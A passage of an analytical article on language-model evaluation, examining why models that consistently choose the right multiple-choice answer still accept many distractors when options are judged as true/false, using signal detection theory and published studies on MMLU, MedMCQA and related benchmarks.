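| LLaMA 2 13B | 1.43 | 0% | 10% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 1.69 | 0% | 8% | 43.7% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1.75 | 0% | 7% | 41.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1.24 | 0% | 18% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0% | 28% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.02 | 0% | 27% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 14% | 37% | 73.0% |

The figures are slightly inaccurate for questions where Wang and colleagues skipped a "None of the above" option, because those questions have only two converted distractors.

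The verdicts are unlikely to be independent. If a model knows little about a topic, it may accept several distractors on one question and none on another, which would raise the all-options-correct rate above the independent estimate. A model that accepts options more readily on some questions than on others might reject keys mainly where it also rejects all the distractors, which would lower the rate. This second effect can't be large for GPT-4o, because the model rejected so few keys. Even if it had rejected all three distractors on every question where it rejected the key, the rate would only fall from 37% to 34%.

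Although the range is wide, the upper limits mean that GPT-4o misjudged at least one option on at least 27% of the questions it had answered correctly in every order, however its errors were distributed across questions. For LLaMA 3 70B, the minimum is 58%. Wang and colleagues could have reported the exact rates, because they had each model's judgment of every option.

### Other comparisons of question formats

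Despite the low distractor scores, a study of reasoning problems suggests that GPT-4o, at least, is not generally bad at saying no. Between October and December 2024, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models the same problems as short-answer, multiple-choice and true/false questions (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, 2025).

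Song and colleagues used 300 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection and 300 puzzles from the bAbI collection. Each bAbI puzzle tells a short story about people moving between rooms and asks where an object was at some point. They added two irrelevant sentences to each story to make the puzzles harder.

Each problem appeared twice in the true/false version, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows the GSM8K results. The multiple-choice questions had five options, and the last, "Something else", was never correct.

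| Model (GSM8K) | Short answer | Multiple choice | True/false, correct answer proposed | True/false, wrong answer proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 75.7% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 98.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% | 47.7% | 37.0% |

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B were better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. For GPT-4o, the difference was not statistically significant on GSM8K but was much larger on bAbI, where the model accepted 67.7% of correct answers and rejected 97.0% of wrong ones. Gemma 7B, by contrast, judged almost every answer true.

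Song and colleagues compared accuracy on items whose correct answer is "True" with accuracy on items whose correct answer is "False", using five models, two sets of problems and four versions of the prompt. Accuracy was higher for "True" in only 19 of the 40 comparisons, and eight of those 19 came from Gemma. These results don't support one of their listed key findings, that models do better when "True" is the correct answer.

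The wrong answers in this study were much easier to reject than exam distractors. For GSM8K, Song and colleagues picked a random number with as many digits as the correct one. If the correct answer is 23 and the question proposes 71, a model that miscalculates and gets 25 will still correctly answer "False". If the question proposes 23, the model has to calculate correctly or guess luckily to answer "True".

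Human markers checked each model's reasoning as well as its final answer. When the proposed bAbI answer was wrong, GPT-3.5 rejected it 92.7% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct only 53.7% of the time. A high rejection rate for random alternatives is therefore weak evidence that a model would reject a distractor that an examiner wrote to be tempting. It does show that GPT-4o readily answers "False", so a general habit of agreeing can't explain why it accepted 27% of Wang and colleagues' distractors.

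Song and colleagues also noticed that models often gave a verdict before working through the problem. Prompting them to solve it first raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on correct bAbI answers from 16.3% to 67.0%, and Gemma's on wrong GSM8K answers from 10.0% to 65.0%. But it lowered Gemma's accuracy on correct GSM8K answers from 98.3% to 77.7%. Many newer models work through a question before answering without being told to, which is one reason the 2024 results may not apply to them. But extra working may help less with a medical fact than with a word problem, because a model can't always work out a fact it doesn't know.

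None of these problems had to pass an invariance filter, and each true/false item proposed a single answer. The same is true of the larger comparison in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to rewrite 11,842 questions from six collections, including MMLU, as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. Each question had three wordings per format, and a model counted as solving it in that format if it answered at least two correctly.

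GLM4-9B, a small open model from 2024, solved 47.7% of the questions as multiple choice and 62.6% as true/false. The true/false score is higher only because guessing succeeds more often in that format. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a program that guesses at random each time would solve 50% of true/false questions and about 16% of four-option questions. GLM4-9B was about 32 percentage points above chance on multiple choice and only 13 on true/false.

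Liu and colleagues' main interest was in training. They trained copies of GLM4-9B on equal numbers of examples, either all multiple-choice or with 30% of the questions rewritten in all four formats:

| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | True/false | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.7% | 62.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple-choice training | 53.2% | 63.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixed-format training | 51.6% | 73.9% | 17.0% |

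Training on multiple-choice questions raised the model's multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but its true/false score by less than one point. This fits the idea that choosing an option and judging a statement are partly separate skills. Because Liu and colleagues report a single true/false score, their results don't show whether mixed-format training made the model better at telling true statements from false ones or mainly changed how readily it answered "True".

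The share of questions solved in all four formats is low largely because the model correctly answered only about a quarter of the fill-in and open-ended questions, so it doesn't measure how often multiple-choice and true/false answers conflict. Some rewritten questions may also have been faulty, since human checkers judged that 91.7% of the rewrites they examined kept the original answer.

### Evidence from newer models

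No published study appears to have repeated Wang and colleagues' full experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, which would mean selecting the questions that a model answers correctly in every order and then asking it about every option. The acceptance rates of 27% to 58% describe models that are now at least two years old, and newer ones could do much better.

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gives one hint that the format still matters. It tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on questions like those in certification exams for Scrum, a way of organising software projects. Average accuracy was about 94.5% on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and 87.5% on true/false questions, even though a guess is more likely to be right on a true/false question. But the two formats seem to have used different questions, so the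 true/false ones may just have been harder. The study notes that a single restrictive word can reverse the answer to a true/false question.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is closer to the conversion step and includes newer models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Qwen 3.5. It turned options from a multilingual edition of MMLU into complete statements, one true and three false for each question. It used 179 questions in each of five languages and asked the models directly, "Is the following statement true?" The study didn't give the models the original multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether a model judged a distractor true after choosing the key.

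The direct question served mainly as a baseline. In other prompts, a student or professor asked for search terms or papers related to a false statement without asking whether it was true. The models objected to the statement, at least indirectly, in 65.3% of replies to these requests. Most objected less often than when asked directly, though the difference was smaller for the two Qwen models. A model that correctly rejects a converted distractor may therefore fail to correct the same claim when a student mentions it while asking for something else.

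## Choosing the least incorrect option

A model can choose the right option and still misjudge the others because choosing and judging use the same information differently. Suppose a model has a *support* value for each option, a number measuring how strongly it favours that option as an answer. It picks the option with the highest support from a list, but when it judges a single option, it calls that option true if the support exceeds its threshold, here 0.5. The support values below are invented.

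| Option | Support | Verdict when asked separately | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | True | True |
| Sydney | 0.7 | True | False |
| Melbourne | 0.55 | True | False |
| Perth | 0.2 | False | False |

This model picks Canberra in all 24 orders, because rearranging the list doesn't change which option has the highest support. It also accepts two of the three distractors as true. The 24 answers would be the same whether the support for Sydney were 0.1 or 0.89.

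With a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, the model would judge all four cities correctly. With a threshold of 0.95, it would reject all four, including the city it always chooses, so it would literally be choosing the least incorrect option.

The four supports add up to 2.35, so they can't be the probabilities that each city is the capital. Australia has only one capital, so those probabilities could total at most 1, and only one could exceed 0.5. Someone who held consistent probabilities and accepted only claims with a probability above 0.5 would never accept both Canberra and Sydney.

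The multiple-choice format hides this inconsistency because the model has to name a single letter. If a researcher instead reads the letter probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, they might be 38%, 30%, 23% and 9%. But when the model receives each city in a separate prompt, it doesn't see its other three answers, so the four answers need not be consistent.

### The signal-detection model

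Psychologists use a mathematical version of this idea called *signal detection theory*. In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, it is the standard method for tasks in which a person must pick one of several alternatives. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, count multiple-choice questions among these tasks. In the theory, each alternative produces an internal response of some strength, and the person picks the alternative with the strongest response, even if that alternative is incorrect.

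For a four-option question, assume that support for each option is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is *d* for the key and 0 for each distractor, so *d* measures how well the model separates keys from distractors.

Suppose the key happens to have support *x*. The probability that one particular distractor falls below *x* is Φ(*x*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability that all three do is Φ(*x*)³. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives the accuracy of the choice:

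accuracy = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)³ d*x*,

where φ is the standard normal density. If *d* = 0, the model can't tell the key from the distractors, and the formula gives 25%. If *d* = 2, it gives about 82%.

True/false questions bring in the threshold, *c*. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* applies the same theory to people who judge whether arguments are valid. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* assumes that people endorse an argument when its apparent strength exceeds their threshold, so people with a low threshold endorse more of the valid arguments and also more of the invalid ones. For a converted multiple-choice question, the model accepts the key with probability Φ(*d* − *c*) and rejects each distractor with probability Φ(*c*). Since the four values are independent,

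all-options-correct rate = Φ(*d* − *c*) Φ(*c*)³.

The accuracy formula doesn't contain *c*. A model with *d* = 2 chooses correctly 82% of the time whatever its threshold, but its verdicts vary widely:

| Threshold *c* (with *d* = 2) | Keys accepted | Distractors rejected | All options correct | All options correct, among questions with a correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 12% | 15% |
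| 0.5 | 93% | 69% | 31% | 37% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% | 50% | 61% |
| 1.4 | 73% | 92% | 56% | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% | 47% | 57% |

At this value of *d*, the all-options-correct rate peaks at 56%, with a threshold of about 1.4. Even a model with this threshold would therefore misjudge at least one option on many questions that it answers correctly as multiple choice.

If a model judges all four options correctly, its support for the key is above the threshold and its support for every distractor is not. The key then has the highest support, so the model must also choose it from the list. But a model can choose the key and still misjudge an option, as the Canberra example showed. Since every question with four correct verdicts also has a correct choice, dividing the all-options-correct rate by the accuracy gives the last column, which is the share of correctly answered questions where the model also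 judged all four options correctly.

This relationship depends on the model using the same supports in both tasks, so it fails for a model that picks an option because of its position in the list.

More knowledge, in the sense of a larger *d*, doesn't compensate for a low threshold:

| *d* | Accuracy of the choice | All options correct, *c* = 0 | All options correct, best possible *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
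| 1 | 55% | 11% | 30% |
| 2 | 82% | 12% | 56% |
| 3 | 96% | 12% | 79% |
| 4 | 99% | 12% | 93% |

With *c* = 0, the model accepts half of all distractors no matter how large *d* is, so its all-options-correct rate cannot exceed 0.5³, or 12.5%. A model with near-perfect multiple-choice scores could fit either of the last two columns.

### What an invariance filter does in this model

In a perception experiment, responses vary randomly from trial to trial. For a language model, it makes more sense to use the normal distributions to describe differences between questions. The supports for any one question are then fixed, so the model makes the same choice whatever the order of the options. With *d* = 2, 82% of its invariant answers are correct and 18% are wrong.

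Wang and colleagues kept only questions with invariant correct answers. Applying the same filter here lowers the share of distractors the model accepts from 15.9% to 12.5% at a threshold of 1, and from 50% to 47% at a threshold of 0. The filter removes only the questions on which some distractor has more support than the key. Distractors with support above the threshold but below the key's remain, and there are many of them when the threshold is low.

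So in this model, an invariant correct answer is weak evidence that the language model rejects the distractors. Real language models may not match these numbers.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Bradley and Massof acknowledge that we usually don't know which version of signal detection theory, if any, accurately describes a task. The simple version used here makes several assumptions that are doubtful for exam questions.

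Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, which models recognition memory, treats the values for different items as independent on the grounds that the items don't systematically resemble each other. But examiners choose distractors that resemble the correct answer. Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are all large Australian cities, and a model might have some support for each just because the question is about Australia.

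This kind of shared support has no effect on the choice, because adding the same amount to every option leaves the differences between them unchanged. But it can change the verdicts by moving options across the threshold. Suppose the shared amount varies between questions and is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With *d* = 2 and *c* = 1, the accuracy of the choice remains 82%, but the all-options-correct rate falls from 50% to 35%. The model would tend to reject every option on unfamiliar topics and accept every option on familiar ones.

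The assumption of equal variances affects the numbers but matters less for the main argument. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives a more general formula for accuracy that also covers cases where support for the key varies more or less than support for the distractors. In those cases, picking the largest value is not necessarily the best strategy.

*Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* uses a variant of the pick-the-largest rule, in which a person chooses the strongest alternative only if it is also above the threshold. A language model that followed this rule would never choose an option it considered false. But it could still consider other options true, so even under this stricter rule, a correct choice would not show that it had judged every option correctly.

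### The least-incorrect hypothesis

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for their results that is similar to the Canberra example. They hypothesize that when a model always chooses the same option, it may treat that option as the most accurate one offered while still treating others as partly correct.

If "partly correct" means only that the model gives the other options some support, the hypothesis is almost certainly true but not very interesting, because language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. The hypothesis has practical consequences if that support is high enough for the model to call a distractor true. The true/false results already show that this often happens, but the explanation that accepted distractors score just below the key on a common scale still needs to be tested.

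The phrase "least incorrect" also fits only some cases. LLaMA 3 70B accepted nearly all the correct answers and more than half the distractors, so it was mostly choosing the most correct of several options it had accepted.

Wang and colleagues offer three tests of the explanation, besides one that uses questions with no correct option.

### Probabilities of "Yes"

The first test uses token probabilities from the four open models. Wang and colleagues averaged the probability of "Yes" over the converted keys that a model accepted. They did the same for accepted distractors, using only the one with the highest probability for each question. They then divided the second average by the first and called the result relative confidence.

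| Model | MMLU: keys | MMLU: distractors | Ratio | MedMCQA: keys | MedMCQA: distractors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16.4% | 16.3% | 99.4% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 98.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 35.0% | 32.5% | 92.9% | 36.0% | 30.1% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 23.6% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 25.5% | 21.9% | 85.9% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 31.2% | 29.1% | 93.3% | 34.6% | 33.1% | 95.7% |

The ratios, in which distractors come close to the keys but never overtake them, are weaker support for the hypothesis than they seem to be. Both averages include only options that the model accepted, and this selection pushes them together. In the signal-detection model with *d* = 2 and *c* = 1, average support is 2 for keys and 0 for distractors, a gap of 2. Among accepted options in the same model, the averages are 2.29 and 1.53, a gap of only 0.76. Taking the highest-scoring distractor for each question narrows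 the gap further.

The ratio also doesn't measure how often the model accepts distractors. A model that accepted one distractor in a hundred could have a ratio of 99% if it was about as confident in that distractor as in the keys.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models consistently consider the distractors less correct than the keys, because all eight ratios are below 100%. But a difference between averages doesn't show that a model considered the key more correct on each question, or even on most of them, especially when the difference is 0.1 percentage points, as it is for LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU.

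The probabilities are surprisingly low. "Yes" counted as the model's answer if it was more probable than "No", so if "Yes" averaged 16.4%, "No" must have averaged less, and at least two-thirds of the probability went to other tokens. Guo and colleagues' advice to check the option mass applies here because the model may have been about to write something else, such as "The", which makes it hard to treat 16.4% as a degree of belief.

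Wang and colleagues also define the distractor measure inconsistently. Their text describes it as the model's confidence when it mistakenly accepts a distractor, but their formula averages the probability of "No" where "No" is more likely, which would measure confidence in rejections. They presumably meant the description in the text, since their argument makes no sense otherwise.

### Selecting several options

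For the second test, Wang and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked it to select all the plausible options. They then examined the cases in which it selected more than one. *Recall* of the key is the share of these cases in which the selection included the key, and recall of the earlier choice is the share in which it included the model's original wrong answer.

| Model | Key, MMLU | Key, MedMCQA | Earlier choice, MMLU | Earlier choice, MedMCQA |
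|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 85.1% | 82.3% | 70.1% | 74.2% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 92.5% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 94.2% | 84.0% | 72.2% | 80.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91.5% | 84.6% | 76.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.0% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 92.1% |

Wang and colleagues take the high recall of the key as a sign that the models recognise it as correct, but less correct than the option they chose. But recall rises with the number of options selected. A program that selects all four scores 100%, and one that selects three at random scores 75%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many options the models selected, or how often they selected more than one.

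The interpretation of GPT-4o's results on MMLU depends heavily on how many options it selected per question. On average, its selections included 0.899 + 0.908 = 1.81 of the two options in the table. If it always selected exactly two options, it picked each of the other two distractors only about 10% of the time, which would be impressive for questions it had just got wrong. If it usually selected three or four, the high recall would mean very little.

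The table also contains evidence against the explanation. Suppose the model ranks the options on one fixed scale and, when allowed to choose several, selects every option above a threshold. Its earlier choice must rank above the key, because otherwise the model would have chosen the key. So whenever the key is above the threshold, the earlier choice is too, and the earlier choice's recall can't be lower than the key's.

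In nine of the 14 cases, the model's selections included its own earlier choice less often than the key. LLaMA 2 13B included the key in 92.5% of its MMLU selections and its earlier choice in 67.5%. In at least a quarter of those selections, it included the key but left out the option it had previously preferred to the key. Either its support for the options changed between the two prompts, or its first choice didn't reflect that support.

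A preference for a letter or position could easily produce this pattern. The questions in this test weren't filtered for invariance, so option order may have caused some of the original errors. Asking the model to consider every option might reduce that preference and help it choose the keyed answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which generally performed better on the original questions, are also the only models that fit the single-scale account on both collections.

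### Removing the model's wrong choice

The third test also uses questions that a model answered wrongly. Wang and colleagues replaced the wrong option the model had chosen with meaningless tokens and asked again. If the correct option had been the model's second choice, the model should now choose it.

| Model | Key chosen, MMLU | Key chosen, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 58.0% | 41.0% |
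| GPT-3.5 | 53.6% | 44.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 50.4% | 34.8% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 46.3% | 41.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 42.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 41.2% |

Three meaningful options remain, so a model that rules out the meaningless tokens and guesses among the rest will choose the key 33% of the time. LLaMA 3 8B scores below this on MedMCQA, and Mixtral scores barely above it.

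A simple correction for guessing lowers these figures. Suppose the key was the model's real second choice on some share *s* of the questions, and the model guessed on the rest. The observed rate is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/3. The highest figure in the table, 58.0%, corresponds to *s* = 37%, and GPT-4o's 41.1% on MMLU corresponds to only 12%. As in the second test, part of this share may come from questions on which the model originally picked a letter rather than an answer.

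Psychologists have for decades used second choices to decide between theories of perception. Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, repeated a 1961 experiment in which people picked the position of a target from four possibilities and then named their second choice. If all errors are unlucky guesses, the second choice after an error should be correct only at the chance rate. Signal detection theory predicts that it will be correct more often, because the correct position usually produces a fairly strong response even when another position produces a stronger one.

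People generally beat chance on such tests. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, five people had to say which of three intervals contained a touch. When their first choice was wrong, their second was correct 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Solomon's results for very faint patterns were mixed. Two observers' results fitted signal detection theory, while the third observer, Solomon himself, did about as well on his second choices as someone guessing.

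GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on MMLU was 82.4%, almost exactly that of the signal-detection model with *d* = 2. By the same reasoning, the signal-detection model predicts that GPT-4o's second choice would be correct on 73% of the questions it first got wrong, but it was correct on only 41.1%.

The figure is much closer to the prediction of a simpler account, in which a model always answers 76% of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 24%. A quarter of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is also 82%, and its second choices are correct 33% of the time. GPT-4o probably falls between the two accounts and finds some questions much harder than others. Mistakes in the answer sheet would also lower the figure, because a model that has correctly rejected an answer wrongly marked correct is unlikely to pick it the second time.

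Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to a lack of knowledge. On their figures, that seems to cover most errors for most models. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about questions that a model answers correctly and invariantly. But the two tests that start from wrong answers don't examine such questions, and the one that does, on the probabilities of "Yes", has a selection problem. The evidence that models accept distractors is much better than the evidence for why they do.

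### When the list of options supplies information

Both the Canberra example and the signal-detection model assume that a language model's support for each option is fixed before it sees the list. But the list itself contains information, which a language model can use to work out an answer it couldn't have produced without the options.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this with 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and MedMCQA. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, and about half were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers compared scores on questions asked with and without the options, using only questions whose answers a program could grade.

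They report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when given the options, and that reasoning models gained even more. o3 can't have gained that much, because it answered 77.3% of the questions correctly without options and so had less than 23 points to gain.

Some improvement is inevitable, since a model that doesn't know the answer can guess from the list. Raman and colleagues therefore define *exploitation* as

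*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub>(*k* − 1)/*k*,

where *A*<sub>MC</sub> is accuracy with *k* options and *A*<sub>FT</sub> is accuracy in free text. This is the accuracy beyond what the model would get by giving its free-text answer when it is right and guessing otherwise. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly in free text would get 70% with four options by guessing on the rest. If it actually gets 90%, its exploitation is 20 points. Nearly all the models did better than guessing would explain.

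The model might also calculate a slightly wrong answer and pick the closest option. Among reasoning models, this accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a model was right with options and wrong without them.

The options alone carry some information about which one is correct. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, without the question, most still beat random guessing. Qwen3 32B beat it by 13 points, and every reasoning model outperformed every other model. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, was usually less exploitable in this way, but reasoning models exploited it more than other models exploited the original MMLU.

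A summary for the later conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* lists ways a model might use the options: working backwards from them, eliminating unlikely ones and picking up on patterns. It also reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made. This is a further problem for Wang and colleagues' second and third tests, which assume that the model believed the wrong option it chose.

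A model that chooses the correct option by eliminating the others may have no strong support for that option. If it were shown Canberra alone, it would have nothing to eliminate. Its true/false answers could then be wrong even with an ideal threshold, because the information it used to choose came from the list.

Raman and colleagues compared multiple choice with free text, so the size of the effect for true/false questions is unclear. A model can still work backwards from the one answer included in a converted item, for instance by substituting it into an equation. It loses only the comparison with the other options. This effect therefore probably creates a smaller gap between multiple choice and true/false than the 30 to 40 points for free text, and perhaps a much smaller one for plain factual questions.

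### Elimination

Someone who rules out three cities and concludes that Australia's capital must be Canberra has judged every option. If models chose answers this way, a correct choice would be much better evidence of correct judgements. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of elimination on small and medium-sized open models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

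In the first, the model never says which options are wrong. A program reads the probabilities of the option letters, corrects them for the model's preference for particular letters, and removes the options with below-average log probability. The model then chooses from the shorter list. Average accuracy for six models rose in all four collections of questions:

| Collection | Options per question | Ordinary choice | After elimination |
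|---|---|---|---|
| Timedial | 3 | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Abstract Narrative Understanding | 10 | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 46.3% | 48.9% |

If the model's support for each option were fixed, removing options couldn't have raised its accuracy. The program removes only low-ranked options, so the option with the most support stays in the list and the model should choose it again. Since accuracy rose, some choices must have changed. The model's support for one option relative to another therefore depended on what else was in the list. However, Zhu and colleagues relabelled the remaining options after each elimination, so letter and position effects may account for some of the changes.

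Zhu and colleagues also report that the probability of the key's letter usually rose after the elimination, by 21.2 percentage points on average for Gemma 3 27B on the arithmetic questions. They see this as a sign of greater confidence in the key. But removing options tends to raise the probability of each remaining one, because the probability of the removed options is redistributed. This can happen even if the model has become no better at recognising the key, so the gain in accuracy is more informative.

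In the second kind of elimination, the model itself had to identify wrong options. The prompt ended with "Incorrect Option:" instead of "Answer:". The program then either removed all the options with above-average log probability, or removed only the most probable one and repeated this until one option was left.

| Model and collection | Choosing the correct option | Removing several incorrect options | Removing incorrect options one at a time | Chance |
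|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Arithmetic | 64.4% | 46.5% | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Arithmetic | 79.0% | 64.7% | 40.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 43.0% | 26.5% | 12.3% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 33.6% | 28.8% | 10% |

If a model used one ranking for both tasks, the option it picked as most incorrect would be the one with the least support. Removing incorrect options one at a time would then leave the option the model would choose directly, and the two scores would be equal. Instead, Gemma's score on MMLU-Pro fell almost to chance with elimination. It could often choose the right answer but couldn't reliably identify the wrong ones, even when it was given the whole list and had no threshold to apply.

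Zhu and colleagues suggest that models see mostly correct answers in training and so have little practice at identifying incorrect ones, but they don't test this. A more mundane explanation may be that the models mostly ignore the word "Incorrect" and name the right answer, since both are base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. They would then eliminate the right answer early and score lower, but the lower score wouldn't show anything about their knowledge of the other options. A current chatbot might do much better.

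These results leave two explanations for an accepted distractor. The model may rank the options correctly but have too low a threshold for judging one true, in which case a higher threshold would fix many of its verdicts. Or the ranking may change when the model judges each option alone, so that Sydney has more support than Canberra. No threshold could then accept Canberra and reject Sydney.

Researchers could tell these apart by checking, for each question, whether the option a model chooses in every order also has the highest probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model judges each option separately. If it almost always does, the threshold is the likely cause. Wang and colleagues had the necessary probabilities for four models, but published only the averages.

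## Yes-bias and wording in true/false judgements

If a model accepts too many distractors, its threshold may be too low, or it may be poor at telling true options from false ones. Signal detection theory measures the two faults separately, using rates that Wang and colleagues published for every model. The *hit rate* is the share of keys that the model calls true. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of distractors that it calls true, so it is the same as the distractor acceptance rate. From these come two numbers:

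d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first number, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the model separates keys from distractors. The second number locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the average key and the average distractor. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study when language models act, calls a positive value of this second number conservative. A negative value means the model calls statements true too readily.

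A model that accepts 84% of keys and 16% of distractors has a d′ of 2 and no bias. A model that accepts 98% of keys and 50% of distractors also has a d′ of about 2, but its bias is about −1. The two models tell keys from distractors about equally well, and a higher threshold for accepting an option would remove the second model's bias.

### How much of the gap is bias

The table applies the formulas to the zero-shot MMLU results. The last column shows the share of distractors each model would accept if its d′ stayed the same and its bias were zero.

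| Model | d′ | Bias | Distractors accepted | Distractors accepted with zero bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.60 | −0.24 | 47.5% | 38% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 1.34 | −0.83 | 56.3% | 25% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 1.70 | −1.06 | 58.3% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1.54 | −0.55 | 41.2% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.64 | −0.34 | 31.5% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.93 | −0.56 | 34.1% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 2.27 | −0.52 | 27.0% | 13% |

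All seven models are biased towards "true", but to very different degrees. LLaMA 3 70B accepted the most distractors, yet it separates keys from distractors much better than LLaMA 2 13B does. Removing LLaMA 3 70B's bias would eliminate about two-thirds of its false alarms, but it would then accept only 80% of keys instead of 97%. The same correction would eliminate about half of GPT-4o's false alarms and only about a fifth of LLaMA 2 13B's, because LLaMA 2 13B's main problem is poor discrimination.

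A better threshold would therefore help a great deal but not solve the problem. If verdicts were independent, the best threshold would raise the rate of judging all options correctly from 7% to about 48% for LLaMA 3 70B, and from 37% to about 63% for GPT-4o. Both models would still misjudge at least one option on more than a third of the questions they had answered correctly in every option order.

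These figures only describe the published rates. Each model had its own set of filtered questions, and the filter distorts the measurements. In the previous section's signal-detection model, with *d* = 2 and a threshold halfway between keys and distractors, keeping only the questions where the choice was correct raises the measured d′ to about 2.6 and moves the bias from 0 to about −0.2, even though the language model is unchanged.

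Pooling questions has the opposite effect on d′, lowering it. If the shared support has a variance of 1, as in the earlier example, a model with a *d* of 2 within each question will have a pooled d′ of only 1.4. A low pooled d′ may therefore reflect a threshold that suits some questions and not others, rather than poor discrimination.

The formulas also assume that support varies equally for keys and distractors. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this kind of assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the probability of each written answer to trivia questions as the measure of support. Support varied less for incorrect answers, with an estimated standard deviation 0.52 to 0.84 times that for correct answers.

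When variances are unequal, d′ depends partly on the threshold. GPT-4o's d′ is 0.57 higher than LLaMA 3 70B's, and with a ratio of 0.6, the difference in thresholds alone would account for 0.33 of that gap. But Cacioli scored answers that the models had written themselves, and the ratio may be different for true/false items.

### Ranking the options on each question

Pooled rates can't replace the question-by-question check described earlier. An option's *yes-score* is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". If the threshold is the only problem, the correct option should have the highest yes-score on every filtered question, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often it did.

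The published rates are consistent with a perfect ranking for each of the seven models. Even LLaMA 2 13B, with a d′ of 0.60, could have ranked the key first on every question. To do so, it would have had to accept about two-thirds of the distractors on questions where it accepted the key, and none on questions where it rejected the key.

For a single threshold to work, the key must rank first on every question, but that isn't enough. Suppose the key has a yes-score of 3 and the best distractor 2 on one question, while on another the scores are 1 and −1. The key ranks first on both, but the first question needs a threshold between 2 and 3, and the second needs one between −1 and 1. A model with these scores can pick the best-supported option on each question but has no fixed standard for calling an option true.

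Even if the ranking is wrong, the model might still contain the information it needs. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six open models with those of *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. It tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every model, the probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with or without a negation. Before post-training, several models' answers didn't reflect this distinction, and post-training fixed that.

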